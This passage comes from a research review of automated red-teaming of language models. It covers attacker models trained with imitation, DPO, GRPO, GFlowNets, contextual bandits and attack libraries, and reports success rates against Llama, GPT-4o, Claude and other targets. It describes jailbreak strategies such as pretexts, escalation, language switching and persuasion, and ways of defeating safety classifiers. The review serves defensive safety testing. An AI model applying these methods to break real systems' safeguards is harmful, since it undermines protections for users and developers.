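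$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid y)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the investigator before the update. At the start both ratios are 1, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. If the better prompt becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, then with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to about 0.53. Training thus widens the gap between the two prompts, and $\beta$ plays the same part as in the KL penalty. After each round the team collected new pairs from the updated investigator and repeated the process, up to 15 times.

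DPO has an advantage here over GRPO with a binary reward. Two prompts that both fail will still differ in how likely they make the wanted reply, so every pair gives the investigator a training signal. This reduces the slow start that training on examples is supposed to prevent. However, measuring that likelihood required the target's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

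#### Rounds that penalise old strategies

DPO alone tended to collapse onto one trick. In some runs, the investigator learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the wanted text. The team's remedy borrows from *Frank-Wolfe optimisation*, a method from 1956 that improves a solution by repeatedly solving a simpler problem and averaging the answers. In round $i$, the reward becomes

$$r_i(a,y)=\log p_{\text{target}}(y\mid a)-\lambda\log\bar\pi_{i-1}(a\mid y),$$

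where $\bar\pi_{i-1}$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. The second term makes a prompt less valuable if those investigators would probably have written it.

Suppose the attackers from earlier rounds would write one prompt 10% of the time and another once in a million. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first gets a bonus of about 1.2 and the second about 6.9, so the rare prompt scores higher even if it makes the wanted reply 300 times less likely. If the first round relied on repetition, a later round might instead write a heading or summary that the wanted text would naturally follow.

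Every round starts from the supervised model, so the examples influence every round. If that model could write only one kind of prompt, the penalty would have few other kinds to push it towards.

The table shows results on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each request, and the team tested the most promising. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the investigator's text is, not how its successes are spread over families.

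| Stage | Success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 42% | 0.333 |
| DPO (first round) | 98% | 0.299 |
| Second round | 88% | 0.287 |
| Third round | 80% | 0.394 |
| Fourth round | 86% | 0.551 |
| All four rounds combined | 98% | 2.079 |

DPO more than doubled the success rate and slightly reduced the entropy. Each later investigator was less successful than the first, but the combination matched the first one's success rate and had by far the highest entropy.

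That last figure is hard to interpret. The entropy of an equal mixture of four models can't exceed the average of their separate entropies plus $\ln 4$. That limit is about 1.77 here if the figures use natural logarithms, so the team probably calculated the combined value differently from the others. The results are easier to interpret in a companion experiment, where the investigator had to elicit ordinary web text. Entropy fell from 0.897 after supervised training to 0.400 after DPO, and the combined rounds had an entropy of 1.432, exactly the average of the four separate values. The combination also found better prompts than DPO alone when the team took the best of several.

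Supervised training alone did far better on one task than on another. When the investigator had to make the target state a specific falsehood, supervised training reached 81.7%, and DPO raised that only to 83.7%. When it had to make the target reproduce an exact harmful sentence, supervised training reached 2.6%, and DPO raised that to 98.8%. Ordinary chat logs contain many prompts that lead a model into a mistake but few that make it recite a threat. The team didn't report results for an investigator trained without the supervised stage, so these figures show what DPO added to supervised training but not how well DPO would have done without it.

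#### Changing the examples

Some of WildChat's users were trying to jailbreak ChatGPT, so the investigator may have learned human attacks along with ordinary questions. To check, Li and colleagues trained another investigator on UltraChat, a collection of conversations that language models had written, and applied DPO as before. They then took prompts that the two investigators had written for Llama-3.1 8B and sent them to other models.

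| Target | WildChat examples | UltraChat examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (used in training) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The choice of examples did not affect the final success rate against the target used in training. But against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the investigator first trained on WildChat examples succeeded on 13 of the 50 requests, while the one first trained on UltraChat examples succeeded on none.

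One explanation is that both investigators found attacks that worked on Llama because of the reward, but the UltraChat investigator's relied on quirks of that model, while the WildChat investigator had learned tricks that work on many models. People wrote the WildChat prompts for a different company's chatbot, so any jailbreaks among them were not specific to Llama. If this explanation is right, examples affect which weaknesses an attacker finds even when they don't affect its success rate.

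The experiment can't show whether WildChat's jailbreaks helped, because the two collections also differ in other ways. The UltraChat investigator trained on 1,049,476 pairs, nearly ten times as many as the WildChat investigator, and its prompts were all under 100 tokens. The WildChat prompts were between 128 and 1,024 characters, with near-duplicates removed. People also write less uniformly than language models do, so WildChat's variety might have helped even without jailbreaks. Isolating the effect of the jailbreaks would require removing them from WildChat, matching the two collections in size and prompt length, and training again.

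A language model wrote the 5,000 goals for DPO in the style of samples it was given from the test set. Both investigators had this help, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it may be part of the reason both reached 100% on Llama. The gap of 13 requests to none is too large to be explained by the choice of requests, but only one investigator was trained on each collection, so luck in training could still explain part of it.

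Both investigators also had a supervised stage. The content of the examples may therefore matter a great deal, but the comparison doesn't measure what would happen without any examples.

### Attackers that plan several turns

Multi-turn attackers have more to learn before reinforcement learning can improve them. They have to generate attacks instead of refusing, use a format that software can read, and stay on the same goal for the whole conversation. Several recent projects use supervised training mainly to teach these behaviors.

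Feng and colleagues tested whether the supervised stage is necessary. Their attacker, SEMA, writes all its messages in advance, without seeing the target's replies. For its supervised stage, they used no outside attacks or known strategies. They began each of the attacker's outputs with a list number, which was enough to stop it from refusing, and let it write the rest. They then fine-tuned it on these outputs without filtering them. MJ, described earlier, has a similar stage but filters the outputs.

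Without this stage, the team's Llama-3.2-3B attacker kept refusing to write attacks and never learned any, but with it the same model improved steadily. The examples did not have to be successful attacks, so the stage served to stop the model from refusing and to teach it the format. The result is therefore weak evidence that imitating known attacks helps. The stage's benefit may also depend on the model. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' single-turn experiments, rewarding the attacker's own text and reasoning overcame self-censorship without any examples.

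Feng's team also tested attackers that learned from their successes without online reinforcement learning. Averaged over three targets on AdvBench, a supervised version succeeded on the first attempt 31.0% of the time and a DPO version 23.3%, compared with 80.1% for SEMA. DPO did worse than supervised imitation here, although it had worked very well for the investigators. The settings differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the investigator team collected new pairs after every round, whereas the SEMA comparison trained DPO on data collected beforehand.

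DialTree, the attacker from *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, first had supervised training on 397 invented conversations. During reinforcement learning, it wrote four possible messages at every turn, sent each to the target and continued from the replies. This turned each conversation into a tree, and the software cut off branches that were badly formatted or had drifted from the goal. DialTree trained only against Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and was then tested on 12 others.

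| Target | Supervised stage only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 6 closed models | 29.6% | 82.7% |
| Average of 6 open models | 44.3% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 51.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 3.0% | 53.5% |
| Grok-4 | 7.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.5% | 71.0% |

After supervised training alone, the attacker broke the weaker targets about half the time but hardly ever broke the strongest, where reinforcement learning then helped most. Tree search explains only part of the gain from reinforcement learning. In a smaller experiment with 200 training goals, GRPO averaged a success rate of about 69% without tree search and about 77% with it.

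The team reports that the trained attacker used strategies missing from its 397 example conversations, such as false pretexts, gradual escalation and switching between languages. This would mean that the examples got the attacker started without limiting it. But people judged what counted as new by reading the conversations, and false pretexts resemble role-play, one of the strategies in the guidelines the team followed to write the examples. Switching languages is the clearest case of a new strategy.

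#### When reinforcement learning erases the lesson

DialTree's training also showed that reinforcement learning can undo what an attacker learned by imitation. After supervised training, almost all of the attacker's outputs had the required format of reasoning followed by a message. During reinforcement learning, the share of invalid outputs rose to more than 70%. Without a fix, nearly every conversation contained an invalid turn within 40 training steps, and the reward fell to almost zero.

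The team attributes the invalid turns to the way GRPO assigns credit. Early in training, about 60% of conversations had a negative advantage. GRPO applies that advantage to every token, including the markers that separate the reasoning from the message, so the attacker learned to avoid the markers as well as the bad strategy. The team fixed this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever the advantage was negative. The share of conversations with an invalid turn then stayed below 50% for most of training, and the reward rose steadily.

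The team set $\beta$ to 0.001, which made the KL penalty too weak to protect the format much, even though the reference model came from the supervised stage. The penalty probably also did little to preserve whatever variety of strategies the examples contained. The examples must therefore have mainly affected where reinforcement learning started.

#### How many examples, and of what kind

The conversations for DialTree followed a method from *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that also trained the target. *MTSA* sorted known multi-turn attacks into four types and generated 400 conversations with written reasoning. It then trained attackers on subsets of 50, 100 and 200 conversations, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and on all 400. After one further round of training, the attacker that had started with 100 examples had the best combination of harmful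 replies and diversity. Adding the more repetitive conversations apparently made the attacker worse overall.

The MTSA attacker then improved over three rounds of DPO against a target that was also being trained. Its average success rate on six models was 58.1% after the first round, 61.1% after the second and 63.9% after the third. The team concedes that their attacker can't go beyond the coverage and quality of its starting data, which relied on manual templates. DialTree started with the same kind of data and gained far more from reinforcement learning, so the limit may lie partly in MTSA's training method. But the two projects used different base models and test goals, and neither reports results for an attacker trained with reinforcement learning alone.

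Two other projects use the supervised stage to set up the attacker's controls. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker a list of 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology. Before each message, the attacker must analyse the target's last reply and name the technique it will use, and a formatting error ends the conversation. The supervised stage teaches this procedure without favouring any technique, and the reward in reinforcement learning then determines which ones the attacker prefers. After training, the successful techniques differed between targets. *PsychJail* attributes part of the attacker's 87.3% average success rate on four targets to the supervised stage.

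In *RedTWIZ* (2025), a separate policy steers the language model that acts as the attacker. The supervised stage trains this policy to reproduce what the model would have written without steering. The examples therefore contain nothing new about attacking, but they ensure that the attacker still writes fluent, relevant messages when reinforcement learning begins.

### Faster learning or a better attacker?

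An imitation stage could help an attacker reach a given success rate sooner, or it could raise the success rate above what reinforcement learning alone would ever reach. None of these projects fully made the comparison needed to distinguish these effects, which requires plotting success against the number of queries to the target, with and without examples, and training the reward-only attacker until it stops improving.

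*Jailbreak-R1* comes closest. In its final stage, each version of the attacker wrote six attacks on each of 5,000 goals, or 30,000 in all. The imitation stage added only two passes over 2,000 examples and sent no queries to the target. After 30,000 attacks, the version with this stage had a success rate nine points higher, which justified the small amount of extra training, even allowing for the work of collecting the original jailbreaks. But both versions stopped there, and the one without examples might have caught up with more training, perhaps after 60,000 attacks.

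The attacker trained without examples seems less likely to have caught up in diversity. In Tava's experiments, attacks had become more alike by the end of every run, and Jailbreak-R1 found that its own training stages generally raised success and lowered diversity. More of the same training would therefore probably make the attacker without examples more successful but even less diverse. This is an inference from other runs, and Jailbreak-R1's tables do not report variation between repeated runs, but it suggests that imitation may affect diversity for longer than it affects success.

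In the SEMA result, one attacker learned and the other didn't. This difference depends on whether the reward can teach a model to stop refusing. If the attacker is rewarded only when the target complies, an attacker that refuses to write attacks has nothing to learn from, however long it trains. A short supervised stage on any willing, well-formed output removes this obstacle.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a rare comparison with a fixed number of training steps and repeated runs. They trained an attacker and a defender together for 300 steps, using three random seeds for each set-up. The attacker started either from its base model or from a version already trained on single-turn attacks. When it started from the base model, the defender ended up less safe on average, and attacks from two sets of jailbreaks succeeded much more often. The earlier training thus made the 300 steps more productive,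 but it was additional to them. It also did not involve imitating human attacks, and the team measured the defender's safety rather than how many weaknesses the attacker found.

The choice of target also limits what such comparisons can detect. Both of Li's investigators reached 100% success on the model they had trained against, so the difference in their final ability was visible only on other models, where one investigator's prompts transferred much better. Measuring success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after each DPO round could have shown whether the UltraChat investigator was slow to find prompts that transfer or never found them.

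## How else can examples and rewards be combined?

When the attacker imitates examples only before reinforcement learning, training on the reward can undo what it learned from them, as happened with DialTree's output format. Some designs keep mixing examples into reinforcement learning. Others use a reward to find attacks and then imitate them. Still others store the examples in a library and don't change the attacker's weights.

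### Examples during reinforcement learning

In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for natural-sounding text that leads a language model to continue with something toxic. Their targets were untuned models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Each conversation starts with a harmless Reddit comment. The attacker writes two possible continuations, the target answers both, and the process repeats from each answer, so the conversation branches into a tree.

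The reward combines the toxicity of the target's reply, the toxicity of the attack and reply together, and the average log-probability of the attack's tokens under the target model. The last term favours text that the target might have produced on its own. In each pair, the continuation with the higher reward is treated as the preferred one in *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). IPO is related to DPO, but it trains towards a fixed gap between the preferred output and the other, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap.

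Toxic replies are rare at first, so most pairs contain two harmless conversations. The reward can rank these mostly by how natural the attacks sound, which teaches the attacker little about provoking toxicity. The software therefore uses a set probability $\rho$ of replacing a pair with one made from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 prompts known to draw toxic text. It cuts a prompt at a random token and has the attacker complete the first part. The original ending becomes the preferred output, and the attacker's ending becomes the rejected one.

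This gives the attacker something to learn from no matter how rarely its own attacks succeed. If $\rho$ were 0.25, only about one in 10,000 batches of 32 pairs would contain no examples. The attacker also keeps seeing examples throughout training, so it is less likely to forget them.

The method's weak point is that Hardy and colleagues label the pairs by assuming that the original ending always provokes more toxicity than the attacker's. That is reasonable early in training, but once the attacker has improved, some of these pairs will train it to prefer the weaker attack. Lowering $\rho$ as training goes on would limit this problem.

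The trained attackers drew toxic replies at 2 to 23 times the baseline rate, depending on the models. They also outperformed a model trained only to imitate part of RealToxicityPrompts, so the gain didn't come from imitation alone. But the comparison covers the whole system, including the branching conversations and the reward for natural text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the swapped pairs.

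*Imitation Guided Automated Red Teaming* (Rengarajan, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) describes another attacker, iART, which uses reinforcement learning guided by imitation. According to the abstract, iART produced varied test cases and drew unwanted responses from models fine-tuned for several tasks, using little computation. The abstract gives no success rates and doesn't specify what the attacker imitates, so it provides little evidence of how much the imitation helped.

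### Imitating what a reward has found

Reward-driven search can also supply the examples. The search then has to find many different attacks, and ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few. A *generative flow network* (GFlowNet), a method also used in drug discovery, has a different aim. It should write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi_\theta(a)=\frac{R(a)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}R(a').$$

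Here $R(a)$ is the average toxicity score, between 0 and 1, of the target's replies to attack $a$. Dividing by $Z$, the total reward of all possible attacks, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Tava's attacker came to use one opening in more than 80% of its attacks. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the rest succeeded 52% of the time. With the same success rates, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would use the opening only 54% of the time, if there were equally many possible attacks with and without it. However, a GFlowNet is trained to generate each individual text, not each attack family, with probability proportional to its reward, so a family with 10,000 possible wordings gets a hundred times the probability of an equally effective family with 100.

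Lee and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply GFlowNets to red teaming. They used a GFlowNet to search for attacks, then fitted a model to the attacks it found by maximum likelihood, the objective of supervised fine-tuning. The second step is therefore imitation of the attacker's own examples. MART's attacker also trained on its own successes, but it searched by varying earlier ones, while a GFlowNet is meant to search widely from the start.

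Fitting a model to the collection can preserve attacks that the GFlowNet found early and later stopped generating, because training penalizes the model for giving any collected attack a low probability. If the collection keeps every attack above some threshold, fitting also stops favouring those with slightly higher rewards. But the model learns only from the collected attacks, so it will probably miss any family of attacks that the search missed.

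#### Making the search more stable

A search that collapses leaves little to imitate, and GFlowNets collapse easily. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attribute much of the trouble to $Z$. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so the usual method, *trajectory balance*, learns an estimate $Z_\theta$ alongside the attacker and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TB}}=\big(\log Z_\theta+\log\pi_\theta(a)-\log R(a)\big)^2.$$

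If the estimate is too low, this loss raises the probability of every attack in the batch, even the bad ones. Over a very large batch this effect would cancel out, because the probabilities of all possible attacks must sum to one and can't all rise together. In a small batch it reinforces whatever attacks the attacker happened to write.

Stable-GFlowNet compares two attacks instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTB}}=\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_1)}{\pi_\theta(a_2)}-\log\frac{R(a_1)}{R(a_2)}\right]^2.$$

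$Z$ is the same for both attacks, so it cancels. Suppose their rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, but the attacker writes the first only twice as often as the second. The loss is $(\ln 2-\ln 4)^2$, or about 0.48, and training makes the first attack more likely relative to the second until the attacker writes it four times as often. The software compares every pair in a batch. This takes little extra compute, because the attacker's probabilities and the rewards are already known.

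Kwon and colleagues prove that this loss has the same ideal attacker as trajectory balance. When the attacker samples both attacks independently, the expected loss is twice the variance of $\log\pi_\theta(a)-\log R(a)$. The variance is zero only if this difference is the same for every attack, which makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards. The proof assumes that every possible attack has a positive reward and a nonzero probability of being sampled, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce the ideal attacker.

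Comparing two attacks also combines the noise in their scores, because a target may answer the same attack differently each time. The team therefore ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal.

Gibberish is a harder problem because toxicity classifiers often give it scores of 0.2 to 0.3, and there is far more possible gibberish than readable text. Suppose 1,000 readable attacks score 0.9 each and a million gibberish strings score 0.25 each. The total rewards are 900 and 250,000, so an attacker that followed the proportional rule perfectly would write a readable attack only about 0.4% of the time, while one that maximized its reward would ignore the gibberish.

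The usual remedy multiplies the reward by a power of the reference model's probability for the attack. This has the same main drawback as the KL penalty, which is that attacks the reference model rarely writes stay rare. Stable-GFlowNet instead uses the reference model only as a filter. It averages the log-probabilities of an attack's least likely tokens and sets the reward to zero if the average is below a threshold. A fluent but unusual attack above the threshold loses no reward for being unusual.

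With these changes, the number of unique attacks rose from 17 for the earlier GFlowNet method to 134, with a success rate of 92%. The new attacks may still include many variations on the same idea, because attacks from the same family can each count as unique. The method also depends heavily on the judge's scale. If a classifier scores one kind of attack twice as high as another that is equally harmful, even a perfectly trained attacker will write the first kind twice as often.

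### Examples in a library

An attacker model can also use examples without being trained on them. A tester can put a few in the attacker's prompt, as Perez and colleagues did with five questions at a time, or store thousands in a library and let another program choose which to include. The reward then affects which examples are chosen, not the attacker's weights.

#### Learning which tactics to combine

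*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, a Capital One project, chooses among the tactics WildTeaming collected. Each instruction combines one of about 50,500 harmful requests with one or more of the 13,311 tactics. With two tactics, there are more than 8 trillion combinations, far too many to try them all.

The program that chooses combinations is a *contextual bandit*. It picks one option at a time, receives only that option's reward, and uses a description of the options to predict which others might give high rewards. In each round, it draws 500 random combinations and represents each request and tactic by 10 numbers derived from its embedding. A small network predicts a reward $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each combination. The program then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and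 picks the combination with the highest score.

This method, called *Thompson sampling*, sometimes chooses an option with a lower predicted reward because the prediction is uncertain. If one combination has a predicted reward of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.3, the second gets the higher score about a quarter of the time. An ordinary language model, Mixtral-8x7B, turns the chosen combination into an attack, the target replies, and the program uses a classifier's verdict to update the network. The program never reuses a combination that has worked, so it has to find similar ones to keep succeeding.

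The team tested a "subtle" setting, which explores more, and an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. The table gives success over 10,000 attempts for instructions with one tactic. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between successful attacks, so a higher value means less variety.

| Target | WildTeaming | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, success | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
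| Mistral-7B, similarity | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B, success | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, similarity | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, success | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, similarity | 0.266 | 0.269 | 0.353 |

Only the aggressive setting more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate, but it produced less varied attacks. The subtle setting raised the success rate by a third to three quarters with almost no loss of variety.

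The bandit also chose which harmful requests to make, so some of the improvement may come from picking easier ones. Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting's 4,500 successes used only 1,052 different requests but 2,933 different tactics. WildTeaming's 876 successes used 864 requests and 876 tactics. The team suggests that the targets had guardrails against certain kinds of request but not necessarily certain kinds of tactic. If so, the bandit learned more about which topics were poorly guarded than about which tactics work.

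On HarmBench, the bandit was given each request and chose only the tactic. It achieved 100% of the goals against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts per goal. If every goal had WildTeaming's 8.8% chance of success per attempt, choosing tactics at random would also achieve practically all of them within 150 attempts. Random choice would do worse than that in practice because goals vary in difficulty, but the published comparison has no random baseline, so we don't know how much worse.

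What the bandit learns carries over to other models. A subtle bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded 18.4% of the time against Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 15.5% for one trained on Llama-3-70B itself. The 15.5% includes attempts made while that bandit was still learning, so the comparison favours the transferred bandit. Even so, the transferred bandit did about twice as well as WildTeaming. An easier target can provide early successes that a hard one doesn't, as Jailbreak-R1's weakened targets did.

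The network has only 2,201 weights when it chooses one tactic, so it trains quickly, but running the three large models for 10,000 attempts took 70 to 120 GPU hours. The bandit's main limitation is that it can only choose from a list of tactics already collected, although the attacker may improvise when it turns an instruction into an attack.

*CART* (2026) starts from a collection of test cases instead of tactics. It tests broadly at first, then follows up the weaknesses it finds, varying later attempts to avoid repeating the same wording. For every target with a baseline, this found more failures than replaying the original cases. The difference was largest for AI agents, which can fail through retrieved text or tool calls as well as their final answers. A collection of test cases therefore seems more useful as a starting point than as a fixed set to replay, though an adaptive tester also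 gets feedback that a replay doesn't use.

#### A library that grows

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to keep the list up to date. One AI agent searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for attacks published in the past year. It rates each paper on novelty, reported success and how much its attack differs from those already in the library. It then writes code for the promising attacks and tests them on part of HarmBench. If an attack succeeds on less than 30% of those tests, the agent revises the code. Attacks that pass go into the library.

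A second agent does the red teaming. For each test, it chooses attacks from the library using a record of how often each one has worked, how many queries it needed and which combinations did well. This record guides the agent's choices as a reward would, but no model's weights change.

AutoRedTeamer achieved 82% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that discovers its own strategies by trial and error. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer achieved 28%, compared with 2% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 14% for the best set of fixed templates. AutoDAN-Turbo did better against GPT-4o, with 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%.

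AutoRedTeamer also needed far less preparation than AutoDAN-Turbo, 82 model calls compared with 60,000. This is mostly because AutoRedTeamer uses published attacks that other researchers had already found, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo's count includes discovering its strategies.

The library is limited because developers read the same papers and can train their models against the published attacks. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by having the first agent also extract the principles behind several attacks and combine them in new ways. The resulting proposals could go beyond any single paper, but they still start from ideas in the literature. The overall success rates also don't separate new proposals from copied attacks.

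#### Anvil

Anthropic's Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel against a model and the classifiers that guard it, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as splitting a request over several turns or asking in another language, but they don't have to. Claude then adapts to each reply, relying mainly on its own reasoning.

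Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers on biological safety by sampling attacks from both and having Claude sort them into 54 strategies. The humans used 48 of these and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common. Yet Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the humans in 23 of 24 pairings of a test question with a classifier, and matched them in the other. It also scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies.

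The six strategies show that Anvil can find strategies those testers didn't try, though others may have thought of them before. Their median score was 0.65, against 0.38 for the strategies that only humans used, so they weren't just unusual attempts that failed. But the counts come from samples of the attacks, and Claude both wrote Anvil's attacks and defined the categories. 智东西 also doesn't separate runs with suggested strategies from runs without them, so we can't tell whether suggestions widened or narrowed the search.

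Anvil's tools seem to matter a great deal. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's best earlier automated system completed 75. The earlier system could return to a previous point in a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies.

Anthropic also used known strategies to speed up repeated testing. For attacks meant to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, it built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Starting from this library shortened an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked versions of the defence in the same order.

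Testing against a library of past successful strategies could overrate a defence that has learned to stop only those strategies. Anthropic therefore also tracked real traffic, where the share of successful attempts to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 5 fell from 18.6% to 8.1%. The drop is consistent with a real improvement, but it doesn't prove that the library measured the defence correctly, because other protections changed during the same period.

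### What each design needs

The table compares what the designs use and how they might find something that their examples don't contain.

| Design | Examples | What the reward changes | Possible way past the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | Prompts known to draw toxic text | The attacker's weights | Reward for the attacker's own text |
| GFlowNet, then fitting | Attacks that its own search found | The attacker's weights during the search | More search; fitting adds no new ideas |
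| Adaptive Instruction Composition | 13,311 collected tactics | A network of a few thousand weights | New combinations of old tactics |
| AutoRedTeamer | Published attacks | A record of past results | New papers and combined principles |
| Anvil | Optional opening strategies | What Claude tries next | Claude's own reasoning and probing |

Nobody has compared these designs with the same examples, target and budget. Their published success rates don't show which is best, because the goals range from toxic sentences to complete cyberattacks.

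These methods also differ in how much access to the target they need. ASTPrompter needs the target's token probabilities to compute its reward, although its trained attackers also worked on models they had not trained against. Stable-GFlowNet needs only one reply to each attack. Anvil can need many more queries, and averaged about 2,800 messages per task on its hardest cybersecurity benchmark. In the test for leaked reasoning, however, it found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

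A library of attacks is easier to update than a model's weights. AutoRedTeamer can add a new attack without retraining, and if an old one stops working, its record will show the failures. An attacker that has learned the examples in its weights needs more training to learn a new attack. It may also keep writing an attack that no longer works until enough failures have lowered that attack's probability.

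In exchange for that flexibility, a library attacker needs a capable model for every attempt. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger version of Claude. Claude's own safeguards can also stop the attacker, and when they were switched on for it, they blocked up to 97% of sessions. Training can work with a much less capable model. Hardy's team trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into an attacker that strongly outperformed the baselines against Llama-3.1-8B.

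Whether an attacker can go beyond its examples depends partly on which component writes the final text. The bandit only chooses tactics, so any new idea has to come from the language model that carries them out, and the bandit can't store that idea for later. AutoRedTeamer can store a new attack as code, and reinforcement learning can store one in the attacker's weights.

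## How far does reinforcement learning get without attack examples?

OpenAI's GPT-Red learned to attack from rewards, without a separate stage of imitating attacks, and broke far more test scenarios than human red-teamers. It is the strongest evidence that an attacker can learn without examples. Smaller projects had already found ways to reduce the slow start and repetition of reward-only training.

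### Rewards for being different

One remedy for repetition is to reward the attacker for writing something new. Hong and colleagues store every attack the attacker writes during training. Each new attack earns a bonus, which is larger when the attack shares fewer runs of words with the stored ones and lies farther from them in embedding space. A familiar attack therefore earns less, even if it still works.

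The attacker was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters and no training on attacks. Each prompt listed three ordinary instructions from a public dataset, none of them attacks, and the attacker wrote a fourth. With the novelty bonus, its attacks on Dolly, a 2023 instruction-following model, were more varied and more successful than those from plain reinforcement learning. In a related test, a stronger KL penalty also increased variety but made the attacks less successful. Raising the sampling temperature helped less than the bonus did.

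Against Llama 2, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies, the attacker found 196 prompts that a classifier counted as successes. Sixteen people each tried for five minutes and found none. But the published examples look like classifier errors. In one, the target politely insists that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the classifier puts the probability of toxicity at 85%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that novelty rewards help an attacker explore, but poor evidence that this attacker could break a well-defended model.

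Beutel and colleagues build variety into the task itself. A language model generates thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker then writes five attacks in a row on the same goal and can see its earlier attempts. From the second attempt on, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{diversity}}\times R_{\text{length}},\qquad R_{\text{diversity}} = 1-\max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}(a_t,a_T),$$

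where $a_T$ is the new attack and the similarity compares only style. Because the terms multiply, the attacker can't ignore any of them. Leaving length aside, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.4 on both earns 0.16.

The table shows jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model.

| Attacker | Success | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.67 |
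| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one step | 89% | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several steps | 79% | 0.48 |

The multi-step attacker's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its style diversity was nearly ten times higher. However, these success rates count any unsafe reply. When the team counted only replies that met the assigned goal, the one-step attacker succeeded 15% of the time and the multi-step attacker 3%. Both had learned mostly to trigger the general moderation filter, which supplied half of the success reward. In the team's prompt injection tests, which measured success only by the question specific to each goal, the multi-step attacker succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model.

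Beutel's attackers were not trained on attacks by supervised learning, but each prompt contained an example, and the first attempt earned a higher reward if it stayed close to that example. The untrained model rarely succeeded with attacks written from these examples, so the examples mainly added variety, and the attacker learned little from them about what works.

### Searching for strategies

*AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the attacker into two models. The first writes a general strategy, and the second applies it to each harmful request. Only the first is trained. If a strategy is too similar to earlier ones, or the rewritten request has lost its original meaning, the attempt ends with a penalty before it reaches the target.

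The team also tests each attack on a copy of the target weakened by fine-tuning on harmful answers, so that the attacker can earn some reward before it can break the real target. An attack earns 0 if it fails against the copy, 1 if it breaks only the copy and 2 if it breaks both. Jailbreak-R1 later used weakened targets for the same purpose.

The team compared this method with plain reinforcement learning and with imitation on 16 open models. The imitating attacker trained on strategies that had already succeeded, as MART's attacker did. These are averages over the 16 targets:

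| | Imitation | Plain RL | AUTO-RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the 100 best strategies | 23.3% | 21.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity between strategies | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Success after defences against the first strategies | 6.2% | 16.0% | 38.2% |

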